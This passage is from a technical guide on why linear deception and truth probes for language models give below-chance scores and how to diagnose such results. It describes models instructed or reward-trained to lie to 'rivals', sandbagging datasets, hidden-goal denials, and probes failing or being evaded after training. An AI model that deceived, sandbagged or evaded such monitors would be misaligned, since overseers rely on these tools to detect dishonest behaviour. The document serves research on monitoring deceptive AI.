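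γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest prompt and 68.8% under the deceptive one. In 1,000 trials split equally between the two prompts, the prompt label and the lie label would agree on 441 honest-prompt trials and 344 deceptive-prompt trials, so γ = 0.785. Only the other 215 trials could be used to tell whether a probe detects the prompt or the lie.

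Gemma-2-9B obeyed both prompts every time, so γ = 1 and the aliasing is again perfect. No number of such trials could separate the two readings. At γ = 0.95, a researcher would need about 500 trials to expect 25 disagreements. A much lower γ causes a different problem. When the deceptive prompt only hinted that Gemma might withhold the truth, it lied on 3.8% of those trials, so γ was 0.519 and the training label barely predicted whether the model lied.

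Some researchers insert a fixed response after each prompt instead of letting the model answer. If the same factual statement follows both the honest and the deceptive prompt, it is equally likely to be false under either, so d_honest = d_deceptive and γ = 0.5 for falsity. A probe trained on these labels can't learn to detect falsity, only the prompt or the state the prompt produces. This fits a result from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which compared about 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance.

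Jayabahu also tested whether probes could tell which answers were actually lies, using five wordings of these prompts. The test included only trials with the deceptive prompt, which Gemma sometimes disobeyed. Each probe was trained on four wordings and tested on the fifth. Only two of the five tests had at least 25 examples each of obedience and disobedience, and their final-layer AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. The second, below-chance score depended on the wording, but it could easily have been mistaken for a discovery about how the model represents lying.

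von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that published probes have related problems. They wrote test sets in which truth runs against another cue. In one, the model gets a sum such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. A probe that mistakes obedience for honesty ranks these backwards. The other two sets oppose truth to the likelihood of the reply and to the beliefs of a character the model is playing. All eight published probes failed at least one of the three tests.

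Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. This training applies the idea behind mixed fitting to a more varied task. But they designed the probe after seeing how the others failed, so the tests are weaker evidence about cues they didn't consider.

Training a new probe on the false answers alone doesn't resolve the ambiguity. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements under honest, neutral and deceptive prompts. For each kind of prompt, they trained probes to predict the "True" or "False" that the model was supposed to output, and the probes did well. The researchers inferred that the model keeps the facts and that deception arises later, when it selects its answer. But under the deceptive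 prompt, the required output is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for one is a probe for the other with the sign reversed. The result shows that information related to the truth can be read from the activations, but not whether they represent the fact or the planned lie.

### Models trained to make mistakes

A better test uses false answers that aren't just the opposite of the true ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. These answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appears. In one dataset, the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negative word such as "not", so a model can give his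 answer without working out the right one.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's examples and applied them to Bob's. They point out that such a probe could have learned to read either the correct answer or the model's output. To find out which, they scored the probes on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, so an AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the correct answers and 0 means it follows Bob's answers.

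Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the output. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes changed in the same way with depth. The reverse experiment was consistent with this, since probes trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts didn't simply follow the output when applied to Alice's contexts.

The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. Two methods that find a direction without truth labels rarely followed the output but were less accurate overall.

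The most direct evidence against a loss of information comes from probes trained with correct labels on Bob's own examples. At the final layer, they had an average AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions, compared with 0.867 for probes trained and tested on Alice's. The models had learned to say something else, yet the truth remained almost as easy to read. Light fine-tuning on a particular kind of mistake may be gentler than other ways of producing false answers, so this doesn't show that training can never remove such information. (Training a model specifically to evade probes is a separate problem.)

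### A model may believe its wrong answer

An inverted probe can also follow the model's own opinion. If that opinion is wrong, there may be no hidden truth to find. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four language models questions about mathematics and film casts, then asked each model whether its answer was correct. Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before the follow-up question.

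A model usually endorses correct answers, so Lu concentrated on correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe for correctness should give the correct answers higher scores. Lu trained difference-of-means probes on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to give the wrong answers higher scores, with an AUROC for correctness between 0.126 and 0.433, where chance is 0.5.

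Lu then tried to separate the two influences. The correctness direction, c, is the difference between correct and wrong answers, averaged over the endorsed and rejected groups. The self-judgment direction, j, is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, averaged in the same way. When applied to the other subject, j predicted the model's judgment with AUROCs between 0.572 and 0.928, while c scored below chance in all eight tests, with AUROCs between 0.167 and 0.441.

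It may seem odd that a direction built to isolate correctness should still invert. Within one subject, the average activation of correct but rejected answers differs from that of wrong but endorsed ones by c − j. Along c, the gap between their average scores is

c · (c − j) = ‖c‖² − c · j

The gap is negative if c and j point in similar directions and j is large enough. For example, if c = (1, 0) and j = (2, 1), the gap is 1 − 2 = −1, even though correctness has its own effect on the activations. These inversions therefore show that this way of extracting information about correctness fails when self-judgment has a strong, overlapping effect, not that the models lack that information.

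Lu's tests cover only high-confidence judgments on questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly over eight attempts. Such conflicts may be rare in ordinary use. But a researcher who looks for lies by collecting a model's wrong answers could easily include many that are mistakes rather than lies, because the model judges them correct.

### What would show that the information is gone?

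A stronger test of whether the information is lost is to train a new probe, with correct labels, on examples from the condition in which the model answers falsely. If this probe scores about 0.5 on independent examples at every layer and every relevant token position, the information may be gone. The same procedure, with the same number of examples, must also succeed when the model answers honestly. Otherwise, the failure may only mean that the probe had too little data.

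When a model lies reliably in a game with two possible answers, its activations can't completely lose information about the truth, because the true answer is always the opposite of the lie. To test whether that information can be lost, researchers need questions with several wrong answers, or mistakes that follow a rule unrelated to the truth, as in the example with negative words.

Linear probes alone can't show that a model has lost information, because a nonlinear probe may still recover it, as in BlueDot's puzzle. But a powerful enough probe might itself compute the answer from other information in the activations. If information that a linear probe could read becomes readable only by a nonlinear probe, the model has changed, but that doesn't mean it has lost the information.

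If an existing probe transfers less well, that is even weaker evidence that the model has hidden the truth. Ying and colleagues applied probes trained on ordinary types of truth to cases where a model changed its answer to please the user. For Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. But a probe trained on the pleasing answers themselves scored above 0.95 in the chat model, so chat training had changed how the model represented the information without removing it.

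Researchers also need to show that the model had the information. In two runs of the inferred-bit task, mixed probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.87 and 0.96. The model had answered allies correctly about half the time, which is no better than guessing, so it may often have failed to work out the bit. Asking the same questions in an honest context, or testing the model before it learns to deceive, helps distinguish a model that lost the information from one that never had it.

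*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a lie probe that failed to flag a model's denials of having a hidden goal, although researchers had trained the model to pursue one. They compared the probe with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and the evidence suggested that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal in that context. When they put an example of the hidden behavior in the prompt, the probe detected the false denials with an AUROC of 0.93. If a probe starts working once the missing information is supplied, its earlier failure more likely reflects what the model had available in that context than a fault in the probe.

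## Why do probe results change with the prompt, the layer or the random seed?

Jayabahu ran the same measurement with three random seeds and got AUROCs of 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531. The model was a Qwen2.5-7B instructed to lie to rivals in the ally-and-rival game, and the probes were trained only on ally trials. A researcher who stopped after the first seed would have reported a strong inversion, but the other two results are close to chance.

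An AUROC depends only on the probe's weights, the test activations and the test labels. Four things can change these:

| Source of change | What varies | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The examples used for training | Refit on new training samples and keep the test set fixed |
| Fitted probe | The method, penalty or starting weights | Refit on the same examples with other settings |
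| Activations | The prompt, layer or version of the model | Score a frozen probe on the same questions in each condition |
| Evaluation set | The examples used for testing | Score a frozen probe on several test sets |

A random seed can affect probe results through any of these. For logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the starting weights rarely matter because the fit has a single best solution, so a seed effect usually comes from the data. In the Qwen experiment, the model had no further training, so the seed presumably changed only the sampled trials.

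### Many directions fit the same examples

Suppose a probe has D weights and fewer than D training examples. There are then at least D − N independent directions v that are perpendicular to all N training activations, so

(w + v)·xᵢ = w·xᵢ

for every training example. With 800 examples and 3,584 dimensions, a researcher could change the weights along at least 2,784 directions without changing a single training score. An L2 penalty settles the choice by setting all these components to zero, since they lengthen w without improving the fit. But another training sample leaves other directions free, so the probe changes with the sample.

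A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the two class means are three noise standard deviations apart, and the noise is independent and equally strong in each of D dimensions. A difference-of-means probe trained on N examples, half in each class, is then the sum of a true signal with squared length 9 and noise with squared length about 4D/N. Two probes trained on separate samples share the signal but not the noise, so the cosine between them is about 9/(9 + 4D/N).

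| Noisy dimensions | Training examples | Cosine between two probes | AUROC of each on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 3,584 | 4,000 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In the first row, two probes work equally well but point in mostly different directions. Real activations are probably closer to the last row.

Two probes with a high cosine similarity can still disagree on a new kind of data. Suppose two cues, A and B, are both +1 for every true training statement and −1 for every false one. Any weights a and b with a + b > 0 classify all the statements correctly. If B reverses in the test data, a true statement scores a − b. A probe with weights (1.1, 1) then has an AUROC of 1 and one with weights (1, 1.1) has an AUROC of 0, although the cosine between them is above 0.99. Testing on held-out examples of the training kind can't reveal this difference,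 because A and B still match there.

The similarity between two probes can also depend on the layer. In one of Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma models, the cosine between the probe trained on allies and the probe trained on both allies and rivals was at least 0.95 at every layer tested up to layer 16, but only 0.40 at layer 24.

### Measuring how much a probe moves

To measure the effect of the training sample, a researcher can set aside one test set, draw many training sets from the remaining data and refit the probe on each. The spread of the AUROCs shows how much the result depends on the sample, and the cosines between the weight vectors show how much the probe's direction varies. The training sets can come from repeated random splits or from a bootstrap, which draws examples with replacement to make a set the same size as the original. As in cross-validation, related examples need to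 stay together, and the results are not independent because the training sets overlap.

Many published intervals come from resampling only the test examples, which leaves the probe fixed. Jayabahu trained probes to tell whether a prompt asked for honesty or deception and tested them on new wordings. A run with 300 trials gave an AUROC of 0.965 at the final layer, with a bootstrap interval from 0.948 to 0.978. Runs with 1,000 and 2,000 trials gave 0.849 and 0.897, both far below that interval. The interval fairly described the uncertainty about that probe, but it left out the variation from collecting new data and refitting the probe.

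### Frozen and refitted probes

Changing the prompt changes the activations. If the researcher also trains a new probe for each prompt, a difference in AUROC could come from the activations or the probe.

Jayabahu separated the two with instructed Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and 1,000 trials of each. One version served as the reference. For each of the other 14, Jayabahu scored two probes on the same rival trials at the final layer. One probe was refitted on that version's ally trials, and the other was fitted once on the reference version's ally trials and then frozen. The refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000.

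Five of the versions ranged from a hint that the model might consider withholding the bit to a demand that it always lie to rivals. Probes fitted on each of these had AUROCs of 1.000, 0.790, 0.998, 1.000 and 0.080, in that order. The frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials where the last probe scored 0.080, and both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials. The low score is therefore weak evidence that a strong enough instruction makes the model hide the truth.

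The drop can be divided into two parts. Let A(w, D) be the AUROC of probe w on data D, with 1 for the reference instruction and 2 for the new one. Then

A(w₂, D₂) − A(w₁, D₁) = [A(w₂, D₂) − A(w₁, D₂)] + [A(w₁, D₂) − A(w₁, D₁)]

The left bracket is the effect of changing the probe, and the right bracket is the effect of changing the test activations. Here the total change is 0.080 − 0.998 = −0.918. Changing the probe accounts for 0.080 − 0.986 = −0.906 of it, and changing the test activations accounts for only 0.986 − 0.998 = −0.012.

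The refitted scores often differed widely between versions that behaved similarly. Among the 12 pairs of versions whose rates of lying to rivals were within 5 percentage points, the refitted AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's scores differed by a median of 0.025 across the 10 pairs that had them.

The activations changed with the instruction. At the final layer, their average distance from the reference activations was 24% of the reference vector's length on ally trials and 36% on rival trials. These changes happened to leave the frozen probe's ranking mostly intact. A different reference instruction might have given a less stable probe, but Jayabahu didn't test this.

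Frozen probes don't always score higher or more steadily than refitted ones. In another experiment, Jayabahu applied probes trained on both allies and rivals in the game where the prompt states the secret bit to the version where the model has to infer it. On a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, the frozen probe's AUROC fell to 0.282 at layer 32, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. The two scores came from different subsets of trials, and the model lied on only 23.5% of the rival trials, but the choice of subset is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

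The frozen score matters most for using the probe as a monitor, and the refitted score for checking whether the information is still there. Either score can mislead on its own. In the Llama experiment, the refitted probe made the change look too large because its training data covered only allies, which didn't determine what the probe measured. In the Gemma experiment, the frozen probe alone would have suggested that the information was gone.

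### The prompt and the layer

Training prompts can affect a probe's results more than anything else about the probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* varied four aspects of how deception probes are trained and kept the evaluation data fixed. Each probe learned to distinguish an honest system prompt from a deceptive one, with the same factual statement after both. The table shows how much of the variance in AUROC each aspect explained.

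| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens to average over | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 23.6% | 18.4% |

These shares depend on the range of options tested. The researchers wrote dozens of prompt pairs but tried only three of Gemma's layers (20, 25 and 31), so the small share for layers doesn't mean that the choice of layer is unimportant in general.

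Changing the training prompts can move a probe's score from below chance to above it. The standard pair of prompts tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. A probe trained with this pair had an AUROC of 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. With prompts about dishonesty under pressure instead, the AUROC was 0.697. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered an awkward question truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that this probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

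The score of 0.697 is probably somewhat too high, because it belongs to the best of 16 targeted probes on that dataset. To test whether the best probe on some of the data is also the best on the rest, the researchers repeatedly split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance. But on one MASK dataset with low scores, the probe rankings on the two halves had a rank correlation of only 0.20.

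The effect of wording can depend on the layer. Jayabahu trained probes on one wording of an honest-deceptive prompt pair and tested them on another, for all 20 ordered pairs of five wordings. Four of the wordings contained contrasting words such as "truth" and "falsehood", and the fifth did not. At layer 8 of Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on the fifth wording had an AUROC of 0.053 on one of the others. At layer 20, every ordered pair had an AUROC of at least 0.962. The probes at layer 8 had apparently learned particular words, while those at layer 20 had learned something common to all five wordings. Whether negation inverts a truth probe depends on the layer in a similar way.

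A plot of AUROC by layer uses a probe fitted separately at each layer, so a sudden change may come from the probe, the activations or both. In one reward-trained Gemma model, probes trained on ally trials had an AUROC on rival trials of 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. Probing only one layer would miss such a change, and probing every fourth layer would not show exactly where it happens.

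### Moving a deception probe to another dataset

Changing the evaluation set can reverse a probe's ranking even if the model and layer stay the same. One researcher tested this on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization:

| Dataset | Honest dialogues | Deceptive dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | 84 | 203 |
| Insider trading | 80 | 91 |
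| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) | 512 | 420 |

The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model, on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on. When they were tested on a different dataset, their mean over 30 results was 0.468, which is close to chance. Only 11 of the 30 were below 0.5. Five of those came from probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging, which scored 0.157, 0.186, 0.205, 0.221 and 0.273. Without these five, the mean is 0.52.

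Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation for the five inversions, because their bootstrap standard errors were at most 0.016. However, the inversions are not independent confirmations, because every model was given the same dialogues, all written by a 70-billion-parameter model. The roleplaying answers are free text and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice, so a cue related to format could have reversed in all five cases. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which also suggests an easy cue.

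The small roleplaying dataset caused a milder instability. With a single random split, the test set had only about 17 honest dialogues, and the held-out score ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the seed. Five-fold cross-validation made better use of the data.

Researchers in this field often use text that the model under study did not write, because natural examples of deception are rare. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) studied how training on such text affects probes. Of the eight behaviors they tested, deception had the largest fall in AUROC when the data came from a different domain.

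Scores can also depend on how openly the test data reveal the behavior. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points once the researchers filtered out text that gave the behavior away, such as a system prompt asking for it. On models they trained to misbehave without saying so, AUROC for sandbagging was 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation. A probe that consistently detects such text can therefore seem unstable if only some test sets contain it.

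### Probes whose sign is arbitrary

Some probes score below 50% only because the researcher has named their two outputs the wrong way round. This can happen with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced to find a truth direction without labels. CCS answers each yes-no question both ways and looks for a direction along which the two answers get opposite scores. If p⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ the probability that the "No" version is, CCS minimizes the average of

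(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the other term discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Reversing the sign of the weights and the intercept turns every p into 1 − p. The squared difference stays the same, and so does the other term if the probabilities add up to 1. A probe that labels true statements "true" therefore has essentially the same loss as one that labels them "false", and which one CCS finds can depend on the random starting weights.

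Burns and colleagues tried both ways of labeling the probe's outputs on each test set and reported the higher accuracy. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) did the same. With 400 balanced test questions, this would raise the average accuracy of random guessing only from 50% to about 52%. It is more misleading in transfer tests, where a probe that gets 90% of a new dataset wrong would appear to get 90% right.

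Mallen and colleagues avoided this by choosing the sign on labeled validation data from the training distribution and keeping that sign on the new distribution. This takes few labels if the probe is accurate. If the probe classifies 90% of examples correctly with the right sign, a majority vote over five labeled examples picks the wrong sign less than 1% of the time. If it classifies only 60% correctly, five examples pick the wrong sign about 32% of the time, and reducing that to 2% takes about 100 examples.

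Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels. If a probe puts two statements in different groups, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, so the group where the probe puts that statement should be the false one. This works only if the probe also classifies joined statements correctly. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, which compared about 1,400 probes on 18 datasets, used labels to choose the sign even for methods it classed as unsupervised. Its author noted this in a footnote after a reader asked.

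CCS can also find a different direction from run to run, and flipping the sign does not fix this. Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran CCS with 30 seeds on nine datasets, using Llama-2-7B, in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. Accuracy was always 98% or 99% on statements about cities, but it ranged from 49% to 90% on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, when they read the activations at the answer token.

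They replaced the search with a formula that needs no random start. It looks for a unit vector v that makes

Σ (v·xᵢ⁺)(v·xᵢ⁻)

as negative as possible, where xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the centered activations for the two answers to question i. The sum is very negative when the two answers have large scores of opposite sign. The method matched CCS where CCS was stable, and elsewhere it generally scored between the best and worst seeds. But replacing v with −v doesn't change the sum, so the sign is still arbitrary.

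The formula also ranks other directions by how strongly they separate the pairs. On datasets where CCS was unstable, several directions did this about equally well. For example, on a dataset about choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the top direction separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones and identified true answers with only 53% accuracy, while the second direction reached 70%. Different seeds can therefore lead CCS to different properties, and fixing the seed only hides the variation.

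A newer method checks whether a CCS probe treats a statement and its opposite consistently. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, paired safe and harmful statements and added "Yes" and "No" to each. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the probe's probabilities for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ those for the harmful one. They define

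Polar Consistency = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] · sign(s⁺ − h⁺) · sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

Contradiction Index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

If the probe accepts the safe statement and rejects the harmful one, its probabilities might be s⁺ = 0.92, s⁻ = 0.08, h⁺ = 0.11 and h⁻ = 0.89. Polar Consistency is then 0.001 and the Contradiction Index is 0.17. Reversing the probe's sign changes the probabilities to 0.08, 0.92, 0.89 and 0.11 but leaves both measures the same. Researchers can therefore use the two measures to check whether a probe separates the statements consistently without having to name its outputs.

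For the same reason, they can't show which statement the model accepts. Sadiekh and colleagues call one pattern "safe-aligned" and its mirror image "harm-aligned", but telling the two apart requires an independent way to fix the sign. They also call a probe "inverted" when it accepts or rejects both statements in a pair, which is different from ranking the statements in the wrong order.

They trained each probe ten times and averaged the results. This is safe for the two measures but would not be for raw probabilities, because a statement with a probability of 0.92 in one run and 0.08 in a run with the opposite sign would average 0.5, as if the probe had detected nothing.

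### When the seeds fall on both sides of chance

None of the three Qwen results at the start of this section is close to a moderate inversion, although their mean of 0.405 looks like one. A conventional 95% interval for that mean would run from slightly below 0 to 0.84. Reversing each probe that scored below 0.5 would raise the mean to 0.616 and make the same data look like a weak success.

A published mean can hide the same problem. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026), as cited by Jayabahu, reports a mean AUROC of 0.376 across four models, with a standard deviation of 0.261, for deception probes tested outside their training domain after reinforcement learning. If the standard deviation is across models, at least one model must have scored above 0.5, because four scores between 0 and 0.5 with that mean can't have a standard deviation that large.

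Scores between the extremes also tend to be the least stable, because they can come from two opposing cues of nearly equal strength. During one of Jayabahu's training runs, the final-layer AUROC for the true bit was 0.828 when the model lied to rivals on 95.9% of trials and 0.372 when it lied on 96.4%. The AUROC later fell to 0.000. A single checkpoint from the middle of this change would have given an almost arbitrary result.

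A stable inversion would stay clearly below 0.5 across new training samples, seeds and prompts with the same meaning, and its size would change little between neighboring layers. It would also appear in newly written test data where the format and other obvious cues differ. The roleplaying probes partly meet this standard because they inverted in all five models, but to meet it fully they would also need to invert on another sandbagging dataset with free-text answers.

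A lack of variation does not by itself show that a result is reliable. If every true statement in a test set ranks below every false one, the AUROC is 0, and so is the AUROC of any bootstrap sample that contains both classes. The bootstrap interval then has zero width, even if the test set is tiny.

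## How should a below-chance result be tested and reported?

A single low score can't show which of many possible causes produced it. Changing the labels, the split, the penalty or the data should affect the score differently depending on the cause, so a series of these checks can usually narrow the causes down. Choosing the checks in advance helps researchers avoid stopping at the first one that gives an appealing answer.

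### Eight checks, in order

1. Check the label coding. Read a few dozen examples next to their labels, and confirm that "true" has the same code in the training file, the test file and the function that computes AUROC. Then use the label itself in place of the activations. A score of 0% instead of 100% means that the code reverses the classes somewhere. This can't detect wrong labels in the files, so someone still has to read the examples.
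2. Compare accuracy with AUROC. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 points to a threshold failure. In cross-validation, also compute AUROC within each fold.
3. Run a two-sided permutation test through the full pipeline, including the choice of layer and penalty.
4. Split the data again with related examples kept together, then test on examples drawn independently of the training set.
5. Vary the penalty over several orders of magnitude, and vary the number of training examples.
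6. Score a text-only classifier on exactly the same splits.
7. Break the results down by topic, template, length and source.
8. Train a probe on data in which the candidate cues disagree.

The first two checks deal with coding errors and threshold failures. The table shows how the remaining causes usually affect AUROC in the other checks.

| Check | Luck | Split dependence | Shifting intercepts | Reversing cue | Anti-learning |
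|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all labels freely | Real score is ordinary | Real score is unusually low | Shuffled scores are low too | Real score is unusually low | Real score is unusually low |
| Split by group | No consistent change | Rises to 0.5 or above | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |
| Score one probe on new examples | Rises to 0.5 or above | Rises to 0.5 or above | Rises to 0.5 or above | Stays low | Stays low |
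| Weaken the penalty | No consistent change | May fall further | Rises | May rise or fall | Stays low |
| Add training data | No consistent change | Rises if the groups grow | Rises slowly | Stays low | Rises |
| Use text only | No prediction | Low if words identify the group | Low with the same penalty | Low if the cue is in the wording | No prediction |
| Compare examples within subgroups | No pattern | Near 0.5 or above within a group | Near 0.5 within a fold | Low only where the cue reverses | Low for examples unlike any in training |
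| Train on disagreeing cues | No consistent change | No change | No change | Rises | No prediction |

Removing a confound before the split resembles split dependence, but splitting by group doesn't help. Pairs with opposite labels are an exception to the "within subgroups" row, because a probe that has memorized them can fail within a topic too. Causes can combine, so the later checks are still necessary after one cause is found.

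### Choosing a fair comparison

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of statistical practice in the study of neural networks, points out that a permutation test needs few shuffles. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is below 0.05. A two-sided test doubles this to about 0.10, so it needs at least 40 shuffles to get below 0.05. Several hundred give a more precise p-value.

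A permutation test can also be too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) tested whether the activations of networks trained to solve physics equations represent physical quantities that vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a quantity's values destroys its smoothness, so every quantity passed. As a harder test, *PhysSAE* ran the same analysis on untrained networks and on networks trained on other equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded 95% of the results from those networks. The equivalent check for a low score is to probe a language model with random weights. If its score is equally low, the result can be explained without anything the trained model learned.

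Text-only classifiers can perform nearly as well as activation probes. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier that used only word frequencies detected sycophantic replies with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97, and the probes beat it by only 0.01 to 0.08. But in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a similar classifier did much worse than the probe on new datasets. The text-only baseline therefore has to be measured on each dataset.

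Subgroups matter because a pooled AUROC can be below 0.5 even if the probe works in every subgroup. Suppose that topic A has 80 true and 20 false statements, topic B has 20 true and 80 false ones, and the AUROC is 0.8 within each topic. If every statement in topic B scores higher than every statement in topic A, the pooled AUROC is

(1,600 × 0.8 + 1,600 × 0.8 + 6,400 × 0 + 400 × 1) / 10,000 ≈ 0.30

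All 6,400 pairs of a true statement from A and a false one from B are in the wrong order. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) calls this kind of distortion the "AUC paradox" and shows in simulations that the distortion can also inflate scores. The paper recommends evaluating each subgroup separately.

Mozaffari and Nadi (2026), in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, found an inflated score of this kind in eye-tracking data. A classifier used the spread of programmers' gaze to predict whether they had understood a program, with an AUROC of 0.72. Most wrong answers were about one of the two programs, whose code had a different shape on the screen. When they shuffled the answers within each program, the AUROC fell only to 0.71, so the classifier was detecting which program a person had read.

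Breaking down a pooled score can also change how methods compare. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trained predictors on programs in one language and tested them on another. For the model Qwen3-Coder, the pooled AUROC was 0.67 for a probe and 0.73 for two methods based on causal interventions. When only programs for the same problem were compared, all the trained methods scored about 0.62. The causal methods' advantage apparently came from ranking some problems above others.

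If training data with disagreeing cues are unavailable, a researcher can at least build a test set in which the cues disagree. *Position* (2026) built one for published deception probes, using harmless text that looks deceptive, such as sarcasm, the false beliefs of a "medieval peasant" character and translations of a deceptive line. The probes often flagged this text as deception.

### Running the same analysis on other data

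The Same Analysis Approach of Görgen and colleagues can find problems that nobody thought to look for. The researcher keeps the whole analysis unchanged and replaces the data with something whose correct result is known. Görgen and colleagues took the idea from software testing, and distinguish three kinds of replacement:

- Design variables are the properties that the researcher controlled. The label should give 100%, and anything that should be irrelevant, such as topic or template, should give chance performance.
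- Control data are other measurements taken during the experiment. Brain researchers might use reaction times. For a probe, these could be the length of each statement or the probability that the model assigns to it.
- Simulated null data contain no effect, so scores over many simulations should average 50%, and a 5% significance test should be positive 5% of the time.

In a counterbalanced four-run experiment, classifying from the label gave 100% accuracy, while the run number gave 50% and random numbers averaged 50%. Only the trial number gave 0%, so trial order was the likely problem.

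Now take an invented dataset of 1,000 statements about 50 companies. Each company has ten true and ten false statements, and a random split puts 16 of them in the training set and four in the test set. There are four templates with 250 statements each, half of them true. Statement length is unrelated to truth. These are the expected AUROCs:

| Replacement for the activations | Kind | Correct AUROC | AUROC with this split |
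|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Design variable | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Company | Design variable | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Template | Design variable | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Length | Control data | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random vectors | Null data | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Grouping by company is the main problem, because the company groups are much smaller than the template groups. Purely random vectors don't reproduce this problem, because the vectors for two statements about the same company have nothing in common. Better null data would give each company its own random vector and add noise for each statement. Length is harmless here, but it could reveal a reversal between datasets.

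A failed control shows only that a variable could cause the low score. To test whether it does, Görgen and colleagues suggest correlating the control results with the main ones. The researcher could repeat the random split many times and check whether the probe scores lowest on the same splits as the company control. Running many controls also produces false alarms, so they recommend correcting for multiple tests, except for the few confounds that seem most likely. Most of these controls need no real measurements, so a researcher can run them before collecting any activations. Görgen and colleagues don't claim that the approach catches every problem, and it can't test a cue that nobody has recorded.

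### A worked case: 38% accuracy

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on the company dataset, using a layer chosen in advance. The probe gets 76 of the 200 test statements right, or 38%. The results below are invented but consistent with the company's expected effect.

The researcher reads 50 examples and finds that all their labels are correct. Using the label as the input data gives 100%. The test set has 97 true and 103 false statements, and the AUROC is 0.33, so the ranking itself is reversed.

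When the researcher shuffles all the labels freely, the AUROC averages 0.50, and none of the 999 shuffles scores as low as 0.33. The two-sided p-value is 2 × 1/1,000 = 0.002, so simple guessing is very unlikely to explain the result. When the researcher shuffles labels only within each company, the average falls to 0.29, and 160 of the 999 shuffles score 0.33 or higher, for a two-sided p-value of 2 × 161/1,000 ≈ 0.32. Meaningless labels therefore produce the same inversion, as long as each company keeps ten labels of each kind.

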